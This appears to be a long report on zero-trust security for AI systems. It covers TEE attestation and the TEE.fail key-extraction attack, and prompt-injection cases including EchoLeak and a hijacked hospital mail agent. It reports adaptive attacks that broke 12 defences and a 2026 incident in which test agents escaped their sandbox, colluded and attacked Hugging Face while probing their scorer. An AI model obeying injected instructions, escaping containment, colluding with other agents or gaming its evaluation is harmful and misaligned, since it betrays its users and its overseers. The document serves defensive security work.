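A hospital that rents a server from a cloud company to run its model may want to keep the weights secret from the company's staff.

1. The server starts the inference software inside the trusted execution environment. The processor computes a hash of the software, called a measurement, and encrypts whatever the environment writes to the server's memory chips.
2. The hospital's verification service sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
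3. The software creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the environment. The processor produces a report containing the measurement, its firmware version, the random number and the new public key.
4. A secret attestation key held by the machine signs the report. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that this key belongs to a genuine processor.
5. The verification service checks the signature and certificate. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, that the measurement matches approved software and that the firmware is up to date.
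6. If every check passes, the hospital encrypts the key to its model file with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the software inside the environment can decrypt it and load the weights.

When a model runs on graphics processors, they have to attest their own state too. In a zero-trust design, the policy decision point uses the result to decide whether a machine may receive the model. The attestation report shows which software started on which kind of hardware, but not whether the software has flaws or the weights have a backdoor. Attestation also has no effect on distillation, because a perfectly protected service still answers a distiller's questions as faithfully as anyone else's.

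### The 2025 physical attacks

The exchange depends on the attestation key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed that they could extract such keys from current Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek explains that their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access and an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000.

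The interposer records encrypted data as it travels to and from memory. The attack exploits the encryption being deterministic, as SC Media notes. The same value written to the same place in memory always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. The researchers could work out a secret key by watching these repeats while the processor handled it. Some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

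An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report. The hospital's verification service would receive a genuine certificate and a report of approved software and current firmware, and would send an unprotected machine the key to the model file. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, which let them run AI workloads outside any trusted execution environment.

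If the verification service accepts any genuine processor of the right type, an attacker doesn't need physical access to the server that the hospital rents. They can buy a processor of that type, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a protected server. They would still have to direct the hospital's traffic to their own machine, which a dishonest cloud employee might be able to do. The verification service can make this harder by accepting only a list of known machines. The list doesn't help if the attacker can open one of those machines, so the hospital also has to ask who can enter the data centre and who handles the hardware before installation.

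SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Both companies treat physical attacks of this kind as outside the protection they promise. Their position is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers in a locked room and mainly fears remote intruders, but much less reassuring for a cloud customer, because trusted execution environments are supposed to guard against people with physical access to the servers.

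*Zero Trust for AI Systems* lists attestation by trusted execution environments among its controls against nation-state actors. The TEE.fail attack weakens the case for relying on attestation against them. The equipment it needs is within the budget of a RAND level 1 attacker. The attack takes more skill than a level 1 attacker has, but a state could supply that skill and recruit someone inside a data centre. Attestation is probably more useful against a curious administrator or an intruder who has taken over a server remotely, since neither normally handles the memory chips.

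Remote attackers aren't completely excluded either. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists several earlier flaws, including CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated part of AMD's protection through software alone, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights by observing patterns in encrypted data. Firmware updates can close some flaws of this kind, so the verification service should reject out-of-date machines, even though TEE.fail also works on updated ones.

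For the hospital, attestation is worth having on a rented server if the cloud company offers it at little extra cost, but it shouldn't be the only protection for the weights. Outgoing traffic limits, short-lived keys and a small list of approved machines all make a false attestation report less useful to an attacker, and the hospital can set them up without waiting for a new generation of processors.

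## Prompt injection and agents with valid permissions

An attacker who can only query a model can make it give a wrong answer, copy it or learn a fact about its training data. If the model can also open files and send mail, text that alters its output can also alter its actions. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the service. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a document in a retrieval store.

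Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, in which users try to get round the developer's rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which work against the developer, from prompt injections, which work against the user. Indirect injection matters most in a zero-trust system because the attacker may have no account.

The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as a single sequence, any part of which can act as an instruction. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases, but programmers can prevent it by fixing in advance which part of a request is data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language has no fixed structure to check in this way.

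An agent that obeys an injected instruction is a confused deputy, an older security term for a program with valid permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them.

### A request to summarise the mail

Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails. The agent can read her mailbox and files and send mail from her account. In one email, an outside sender asks whoever handles the mail to forward the latest supplier contract to a certain address. The agent treats this request as part of its task.

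| Step | What the enforcement point checks | Why the request passes |
|---|---|---|
| The outside email arrives | Malware, spam and the sender's domain | It is a plain business message with no attachment |
| The manager starts the agent | Her identity and the state of her laptop | She is who she claims to be, on an approved machine |
| The agent reads the mailbox | The agent's credential and her permission | She gave it access, and the task needs it |
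| The agent opens the contract | Whether it may read her files | The contract is one of her files |
| The agent sends the contract | Whether it may send from her account, and how often | It is one message, well below the limit |
| The agent returns its summary | Whether her session is still valid | It is |

Every decision is correct given the information the policy engine has. The idea of sending the contract came from the outside sender. That fact would change the outcome, but nothing in the sequence recorded it. The model processed the request and all 40 emails together, then produced a tool call with no reliable indication of which sentence had caused it. The log shows the manager's agent sending the manager's file, so an investigator might well suspect the manager.

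A user may not notice that an injected instruction has changed what her agent does. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested a scenario like this in a public competition. An injected email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data left the organisation, but the user would miss the deadline. They argue that people usually look only at an agent's final answer, because the full record of its actions is too long to inspect.

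### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June as CVE-2025-32711.

According to Reddy and Gujral, the attacker only needed to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved internal documents along with the email and followed the instructions hidden in it. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, although someone did have to use Copilot.

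Copilot could not send mail on its own, so the attack leaked the data through the answer Copilot displayed. The answer included an outside image whose address contained confidential text. When the employee's software automatically fetched the image, the request delivered that text to the attacker. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links and a list of approved sites for loading content. The attack got past all three, and it bypassed the approved list by going through a listed Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses.

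Requiring authorisation for every tool call would not have blocked the last step, because displaying an answer isn't a tool call. The output therefore needs its own enforcement point. The list of approved sites also gave little protection, because one of those sites could forward requests to any other site.

*The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, describes EchoLeak as an exploit used for "mass-scale data exfiltration", but Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone using it outside research. The case therefore shows that the attack worked on a widely used product, but it doesn't establish that anyone used it to steal data.

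### Retrieval stores, memory, tools and chains of agents

Poisoning a retrieval store is much easier than poisoning a model's training data, because the attacker needs only one document that a likely question will retrieve. If a supplier is allowed to upload its own price list, the store's access check correctly admits the file even when it contains a malicious instruction, and every employee whose question retrieves the file is exposed. Recovery is also easier, because deleting the document removes the instruction.

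An agent's memory makes recovery harder. Suppose an outside email leads the manager's agent to save a note that the finance office wants copies of all contracts sent to a certain address. A week later, the agent reads the note and complies. The email may be gone by then, and the provenance record names the agent as the note's author. The agent should therefore save each note with a list of the sources it had read before writing it. If the list includes an outside email, later checks can treat the note as outside text.

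Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) lists memory poisoning among current threats and warns that monitoring must account for attacks that succeed through persistence. Although Anthropic sells agents and security products, it acknowledges in the guide that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

Malicious tools can also inject prompts through their descriptions. A model typically chooses between tools by reading descriptions written by their developers, which are included in its prompt. A malicious description can therefore influence the model even if the agent never calls that tool. A team can approve the wording and record its hash, as it would pin a software package, so that a later change triggers a new review. Pinning doesn't protect against malicious content in a tool's output, such as a web page that a legitimate search tool may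 return.

Two more problems appear when agents call other agents. If the manager's agent asks a records agent to fetch the contract, the records agent receives only a request from a known colleague's agent, not the email that prompted it. If the records agent can also read files that the manager can't, the attacker gains access to them. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* deals with the second problem by having the policy decision point check the whole chain, back to the person who started it, so that no agent exceeds the authority passed to it. This check doesn't stop an injected instruction that stays within the manager's authority, because every delegation in the chain is valid.

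### What a separate identity and a delegation token add

If an agent uses the manager's login, the hospital can't distinguish her actions from the agent's, and revoking the agent's access locks her out too. Campbell proposes giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person it acts for, and having an enforcement point authorise every tool call. The agent would have only the permissions its current task requires. For example, an agent with general permission to read files could be limited to a single folder for one task.

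He also specifies an Agent Delegation Token, a digital certificate with four added parts.

| Part | What it contains | What it could do for the manager's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | A hash and version of the model, with links to its registry and provenance record | Stop someone from substituting another model |
| Tool permissions | Allowed kinds of tool, the resources each may reach, limits on use, and whether a person must approve | Allow reading the inbox and nothing else |
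| Delegation limits | How many further agents may receive authority, and which permissions may pass to them | Prevent a handover to the records agent |
| Session details | The session, the person, a ceiling on data classification and, optionally, a hash of the task description | Tie each action to her request in the log |

The token should last no more than an hour. Before issuing one, the system authenticates the person, confirms that the requested permissions don't exceed that person's own, checks the model against the registry and applies the policy for the task.

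The attack on the manager's mail would fail if the token for the summary task allowed the agent to read the inbox but not to open other files or send anything. The model might still follow the injected instructions, but the gateway would refuse the forbidden calls. Because this protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, it is the best first measure for any agent with a narrow task.

Limiting an agent's token to its task gives less protection as the task widens. If a manager asks the agent to answer suppliers' questions and attach documents where needed, the token has to allow reading contracts and writing to outside addresses. An injected request to send a contract to an outside address then falls within the agent's permissions. Authorising each tool call limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it does not prevent the hijacking, as Campbell claims it does.

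The token doesn't establish whose instruction the agent is following. Its task hash is for later audit and can show only whether two task descriptions are identical, not whether sending a contract is part of the task "summarise my mail". Under one interpretation of zero trust's fourth tenet, described earlier, the policy would consider where an instruction came from. Adding a field for this to the token wouldn't be enough, because something trustworthy would have to fill it in. The model can't be trusted to do this because the attacker may already have misled it.

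Human approval can prevent some of these attacks if the request names the file and the recipient. Users who are asked only whether the agent may send mail will probably approve, especially after many such requests.

The specification is a proposal for others to refine. A limit of 0 on delegation forbids it, but a limit of 0 on a tool's use means unlimited use, so a team that set a tool's limit to 0 to forbid it would instead leave its use unlimited. The listed tool types include web requests and file access but no separate type for mail, so a team would have to add one or control mail through a broader type.

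### Twelve defences under attack

Many developers try to stop the model from obeying injected text. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They suspected those rates were low because the original tests used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks that were not tailored to the defence.

Their own attacks adapted, using a program that proposed a text, measured how close it came to succeeding, changed it and tried again. Some versions used a language model trained by trial and error, and others used a search that kept and altered the most promising texts. With access to a model's internals, the researchers could also calculate changes from its gradients. They ran an online contest with more than 500 people as well.

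| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO (against jailbreaks) | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
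| Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

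These results differ greatly from those of the older tests, in which fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. One successful approach presented the harmful action as a step required to finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the agent treats the harmful action as part of that request.

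On a selected group of scenarios, the human contestants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either, though Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

The study measured whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. The researchers assumed ample computing power, and when they attacked the filters, their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker emailing a hospital wouldn't get that score, but one who knows which detector the hospital uses may be able to obtain a copy and practise on it, so keeping the score secret offers only limited protection. The success rates come from different tests, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the 12 defences.

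### Results on newer models

Developers have since trained their models to resist injection better. Dziemian and colleagues report a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In 32 of them, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

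Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But they had to succeed in a single turn and couldn't adjust their approach as the agent responded. Some attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker may not need to develop a new attack for each product.

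A success rate per attempt can be misleading. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another test by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition. In that test, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, about nine times the rate in the competition, which included every participant's failed attempts. The success rate rose to 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100.

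If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.047, this gives 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured 63% is much lower than 99%, which suggests that the model resists some attacks consistently and is weak against others. A team therefore can't calculate its long-run risk from the figure for one attempt. It needs to test as many attempts as an attacker could plausibly make.

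Results published in July 2026 are better. On a Gray Swan benchmark quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers got past Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate set of 129 tests of browser agents. These figures come from Anthropic's own report on its model, although an outside firm designed the benchmark.

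Zero successful attacks in 129 tests is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the tests were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. New attacks are also unlikely to resemble a random sample of old ones.

Comparing figures from different dates requires similar caution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and the organisers plan new scenarios for each round. A lower rate in a later round might reflect a better model, different scenarios or less skilful contestants. A fair comparison tests the models in the same round.

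Even a low injection success rate matters to an organisation with many agents. At 0.2%, the single-attempt figure for Opus 5, one malicious email to each of 5,000 employees would produce about ten successes if the benchmark matched real conditions. The benchmark probably overstates the danger of a crude email and may understate that of a carefully researched one. A resistant model is worth choosing, but organisations should still set its permissions on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

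### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some designs limit the influence of outside text without asking the model to recognise an attack. For the manager's mail, one would work like this:

1. A planning model receives only her request and writes the steps: fetch the mail, summarise each message, display the result.
2. A second model reads the messages but has no tools, and returns only text.
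3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.

The injected paragraph reaches only the second model. That model might produce a false summary, but it can't send the contract, because the plan has no step for sending. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. Several of its developers, including Carlini, also worked on the study that broke the 12 defences.

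Planning the steps before reading the mail makes the system less flexible. If the manager says, "Do whatever the finance office asks in this morning's mail," nobody can plan the steps without reading the mail. The system then has to refuse, ask her to approve each step, or let the mail influence the plan and give up some of its protection.

Information-flow control handles more of these cases by attaching labels to data. Let U be 1 if an outsider could have influenced a value and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the value is confidential. A result takes the highest U and the highest C of everything that went into it. The software could then apply this rule:

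refuse to send if U(recipient) = 1 and C(content) = 1

In the attack on the manager, the address came from an outside email and the contract is confidential, so the software refuses to send the contract there. It could apply the same rule to images in a displayed answer, which would cover a leak like EchoLeak's. The email's wording doesn't affect the result, because the rule doesn't interpret the text.

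The rule also blocks legitimate work. If a new supplier emails its address and the manager wants to send the supplier a confidential contract, the software blocks the email until she confirms the address herself. The problem is worse if one model reads the whole mailbox at once, because everything it writes then has both labels and the agent can't send anything. Engineers have to divide the work into small steps to keep the labels useful, which adds model calls and complexity. Before adopting the design, a team should run its ordinary tasks with and without the rule and count how many the agent can no longer finish.

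Microsoft has developed a system of this type called FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection "deterministically", which is fair because the rule gives the same result for the same labels, whatever the attacker writes. The guarantee covers only the flows the rule checks, and it depends on the labels being correct. It doesn't ensure that the text is true, so an outsider could still persuade the agent to leave the deadline out of the manager's summary.

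### Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

An agent may also misuse its access without outside interference. The largest known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected computing cluster. Some of the access began with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Checking such a credential can confirm that it is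 valid, but not that the right person is using it.

The agents were wrongly assumed to be isolated because they had no direct internet access. They could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents exploited flaws in the service, which gave them a route to the internet. OpenAI concludes that blocking direct access is insufficient when a workload can reach shared services that have their own internet connections. EchoLeak had depended on a similar indirect route through an approved service.

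The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents communicated through the same package service, which wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent could leave a message with only the minimal permissions needed to install a package. Least privilege had limited what each agent could do there, but nobody had treated a shared record of activity as a means of communication.

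No outsider had told the agents to attack. METR attributes the attack mainly to the agents' efforts to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for the answers. Broken tasks also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. OpenAI also says that messages from other agents led some models away from their assigned goals. This resembles indirect injection, except that the text came from other agents.

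A monitoring tool gave an early warning on 27 June, when it flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to the same type of test, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that the instructions and software around its commercial products could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both claims come from the company's own tests after the event. METR's investigators had six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and did not check OpenAI's report.

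The hospital's mail agent is unlikely to find new flaws in a package service, but it may have similar indirect connections. An agent with no internet access might still write to a ticket system that emails outside suppliers, and two supposedly separate agents might share a folder. For each agent, the map should show every service it can reach and everything those services can reach, including any place where one agent can leave text for another.

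## Ways the zero-trust checks themselves fail

OpenAI blocked its test agents' direct internet access but left another path open. Zero-trust checks can fail because one is missing, as happened here, or even while all of them are running.

### Four missing checks

*Zero Trust for AI Systems* lists four failure modes that leave AI systems exposed: teams trust model artifacts implicitly, accept data from unverified sources, sign a model once without validating it again, and run AI workloads without their own identity. Campbell says each needs its own correction, but he arranges his table of controls by attacker and attack, so the corrections below come from the rest of his design. The hospital could run the tests on a staging copy of its X-ray service.

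| Missing check | How it shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody verifies the model artifact | The service loads a harmlessly altered copy of the model | Load models only from the registry, after checking the signature |
| Nobody verifies the data source | Staff pick ten training images at random and can't trace them | Authenticate the source at ingestion and record a hash and provenance |
| Nobody checks the signature again | The log has one verification at release, then months of loads without any | Verify at every load and at intervals while the model runs |
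| The workload has no runtime identity | The log gives a network address where the job's name should be | Issue a credential to each job and attest the machine it runs on |

Campbell proposes counting missing checks and calls the total "assurance debt". It covers AI assets without signatures, data flows without records of origin, inference endpoints without an enforcement point, and agents without delegation tokens. A hospital with no assurance debt could still have checks that run every time but give false assurance.

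### Checking origin instead of behaviour

A signature check establishes who released a model, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether the model finds tumours. Campbell's two integrity scores have the same limit because they only compare hashes.

Access logs don't reveal this failure, because a backdoored model produces the same entries as a sound one. Marshall and colleagues ask reviewers how they would notice outputs that are wrong but raise no errors, and whether they can track true and false positive rates across several models. Each week, the hospital could compare the model's findings with doctors' final diagnoses, separately for each scanner.

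To test the release process, staff could train a bad model on reversed labels, sign it properly and submit it to the staging registry. If the registry releases it, the check verifies only where a model came from. The fix is to require both a signature and a passed evaluation for the same hash, using test cases that the model's builders can't edit. This would block a model that performs badly, though a backdoor with an unknown trigger could still get through.

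### Changes after the check

A check establishes only what was true when it ran. Conditions can change between what security engineers call the "time of check" and the "time of use". An attacker might replace a model file after the loader has verified it but before the loader reads it. A contractor's session might stay open after the contractor is dismissed. In Campbell's worked example, staff update the assistant's retrieval index every week, so a fingerprint taken at deployment is soon out of date.

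Repeating a check shortens the time an altered model can run undetected but doesn't eliminate it. If a hash check runs every T hours and the change can happen at any moment, the altered model runs for T/2 hours on average before the next check. With a daily check and 50 X-rays an hour, the altered model would read about 12 × 50 = 600 images.

The team should use timestamps to look for requests that succeeded after someone revoked the credential, and for model loads with no verification just before them. It can also revoke a test account in the middle of a session and time how long the account keeps working. Campbell wants revocation of an agent's token to take effect within the session timeout. But he would let a token last up to an hour, so if a session also lasts an hour, revoking the token may be no faster than waiting for it to expire.

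The loader should read the file into memory, hash those bytes and load the same bytes, so that swapping the file after it is read has no effect. Events such as a dismissal or a new index should immediately trigger a new access decision.

### Several workloads on one credential

If the hospital's training job, its evaluation script and the tool that exports images to the labelling contractor all log in as "ml-pipeline", that account needs every permission any of them needs. Someone who takes over the export tool can then also read the evaluation cases.

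Sharing the account also weakens behavioural monitoring. According to SecurityWeek, a policy engine that evaluates each request separately is fast but may miss an attack that stays within the user's allowed role. An engine that evaluates recent activity may detect an unusual pattern, but few patterns are unusual when three jobs share one account.

A shared credential appears in the logs as one identity that is active on several machines at once, or that performs a mix of actions no single job does. Revoking it in staging shows how many jobs depend on it.

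Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warns that shared service-account passwords are among the first things an attacker will find when using an AI model to analyse the code. It recommends giving every workload its own cryptographic identity and having each service accept connections only from callers named in its policy. The receiving service has to enforce that policy, because an attacker who controls the sender can switch off any rule enforced there. For agents, Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* asks whether the team can tell an agent's actions from its user's.

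### A filter used as a gate

Campbell's sample log entry shows a prompt-injection score of 0.02 beside the decision "ALLOW". The score is only an estimate, so if a team uses it to decide which prompts to allow, some attacks will get through, and attackers can keep trying.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent. Over 1,000 attempts:

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

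If a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, about ten should succeed. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. To reduce that chance to 1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.999%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the result depends heavily on how they are related. This table's assumptions are illustrative. In each case, a first attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

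| How the attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Each is independent | 99.996% after 1,000 attempts |
| All are identical, and the filter always treats identical text the same way | 1%, however many the attacker sends |
| The filter blocks everything for half of the possible goals and lets through 2% for the other half | About 50% after 1,000 attempts at one goal |
| The attacker learns, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points after each refusal | 83% after 50 attempts, compared with about 40% if they were independent |

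The third row may fit the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier, which succeeded less often than they would have if the attempts were independent. The fourth row is closer to the adaptive attacks on published defences. So the figure that assumes independence is too high for an attacker who repeats one idea and too low for one who learns from refusals.

A typical sign in the logs is a run of refusals followed by the acceptance of a similar request. This may be hard to investigate with Campbell's logs, which keep information about each request but not its content. His sample entry also omits the filter's version and the score at which it blocks, so nobody could tell how close the request came to refusal. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends logging prompts and context, which would help but, at a hospital, would create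 another store of patient data to protect.

The filter is still worth having, but its approval shouldn't give a request any extra permissions. A team can test this by switching the filter off in staging and repeating its test attacks. If a serious harm becomes possible, only the filter was preventing it. That harm also needs a fixed rule against it, such as a ban on sending confidential files outside. Suspending an account after several refusals also helps, though less against an attacker with many accounts.

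### Checks skipped under load

Besides the log-only checks described earlier, Campbell suggests precomputed decisions for services that can't wait. A team that chooses either option knows what it has given up, so both are less dangerous than a gateway that stops enforcing a check without anyone noticing.

Suppose the hospital's gateway waits 200 milliseconds for the content filter and lets the request through if the filter hasn't finished. The filter normally takes 80 milliseconds, but during a flood of traffic it takes 500, so every request passes unfiltered. An attacker can cause the flood and then send a request that the filter would have blocked.

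The team can find skipped checks by comparing the number of answers the service gave with the number of decisions the filter logged. If there were 100,000 answers and 97,400 logged decisions, 2,600 answers went out unchecked. The gateway should log "skipped" as a separate outcome, because a missing entry is easy to overlook. The team should also send a known bad request during a load test, then disconnect the policy engine in staging and see what still gets through.

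The usual fix is to refuse any request the system can't check, which engineers call failing closed. But this lets an attacker stop the service by overloading the check, and in an emergency department that could harm patients. The hospital could let scanners that authenticated within the last hour keep receiving readings while it refuses requests from outside clinics and any change to the model. Staff need to agree on such a rule before an emergency.

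### When the decision component is compromised

SP 800-207 has a chapter on seven threats associated with zero trust. The corrections in the table come from that publication, and the signs are ones a team could look for.

| Threat | What can happen | Possible sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subverted decisions | An administrator changes the rules without approval or by mistake, or a compromised policy administrator opens a path | The rules in force differ from the approved copy | Log and audit every configuration change |
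| Denial of service | An attack or a hosting provider's mistake makes the policy components unreachable | Timeouts across many resources | Run copies in several places or in a well-secured cloud |
| Stolen credentials and insiders | An attacker uses everything the account may reach | Access outside the account's usual pattern | Multi-factor authentication and checks on behaviour |
| Limited visibility | Monitoring tools can't read encrypted traffic | Large transfers that nobody can inspect | Analyse sources, destinations and other metadata |
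| Stored monitoring data | Logs and policies show an attacker which accounts are valuable | Unusual reading of logs or policies | Strict access through dedicated administrator accounts |
| Proprietary formats | The organisation can't easily leave a supplier with a security problem | A trial migration fails or costs too much | Assess a supplier's security and the cost of switching |
| Automated administrators | Software makes wrong decisions, or an attacker tricks it or steals its credentials | Its decisions differ from human reviewers' | Regular retuning to correct mistaken decisions |

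Subverted decisions are the hardest to detect, because the engine that makes them also produces the log entries. An audit of configuration changes catches an attacker only if they changed the configuration in the normal way. Campbell's checklist includes decision logs that are signed or append-only and contain enough context to reconstruct each decision. With such a log, the hospital could replay yesterday's requests through a clean copy of the engine and investigate every decision that differs. The replay would miss false inputs, such as an attestation report signed with a stolen hardware key, because the clean copy would accept them too. The hospital should also keep the log where the engine's administrators can't alter it and require two people to approve each rule change.

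In 2020, Rose and colleagues described the authentication of automated administrators as an open issue, and it has become more relevant since. They warned that software might need only an API key for a task that requires multi-factor authentication from a person. An attacker who can interact with the software might then use it as a confused deputy, tricking it into using its influence over the policy engine to grant access.

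Anthropic now recommends having an AI model investigate every security alert before a person sees it. The model gets read-only access and people decide how to contain an incident, so a deceived model can't change a rule. But alerts can contain text written by attackers, which might persuade the model to dismiss a real attack. Anthropic suggests starting with one noisy type of alert and comparing the model's conclusions with a human reviewer's for two weeks, which would measure ordinary mistakes. To test for manipulation too, the hospital should add some alerts with planted instructions and have a person keep reviewing a random sample of the alerts the model dismisses.

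### Impossible or only tedious

Several of these corrections only slow an attacker down. In an April post, Anthropic argues that such friction has lost much of its value because an attacker with AI can work through tedious steps. Its examples include rate limits, non-standard network ports, extra machines to pass through and login codes sent by text message. Anthropic prefers controls that would hold against an attacker with unlimited patience, such as credentials tied to hardware, tokens that expire and the absence of a network path. It bases this ranking on controls it has seen hold or weaken, but publishes no measurements.

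Anthropic's zero-trust guide for agents followed in May 2026, with three tiers of controls and an eight-phase plan for adopting them. It also turned the argument into a design test, which *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review of the guide, quotes as "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" Sean Connelly, a co-author of SP 800-207, highlighted the test when he recommended the guide.

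Whether a control makes an attack impossible or only adds friction depends on the attack. Removing an agent's permission to send mail makes it impossible for an injected instruction to leak a file by mail from that agent, but does not prevent a leak through an image in its answer. An expiring token does not stop a thief who uses it before it expires. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* classifies credential rotation and network segmentation as friction, although they closely resemble the expiring tokens and absent paths that Anthropic prefers. A team should therefore write down the attack before it applies the test.

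Published notes quote Anthropic's guide as assuming a "near-zero per-attempt cost". The reviewer in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects that attempts cost money, since an attacker has to pay for the tokens its agents use. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with independent probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. At an illustrative five cents an attempt, an attacker pays about $5 to get past a filter that stops 99% of attempts, and about $5,000 if it stops 99.999%. The higher price would deter someone with a RAND level 1 budget of $1,000, but not a state. Friction can therefore protect something of low value. The reviewer still concedes that Anthropic's assumption is probably "true enough" for now.

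The same review criticises the guide for naming no authors or sources, and for a history that jumps from a 1994 doctoral thesis to SP 800-207 and leaves out the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. But it calls the security advice competent and the design test the most useful part. These faults are a reason to check the guide's factual claims against other sources, but they don't weaken the test, which a team can judge for itself.

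*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* raises the more serious objection that an authenticated agent in an isolated environment is still dangerous. It says the guide has good controls on identity, credentials and tools but doesn't settle whether a particular action belongs to the current task. It proposes a separate authority that issues a short-lived grant for each operation, such as permission to run the tests in one code repository for five minutes. Another component would verify the grant before carrying out the operation. An agent that delegates work would pass on a narrower grant.

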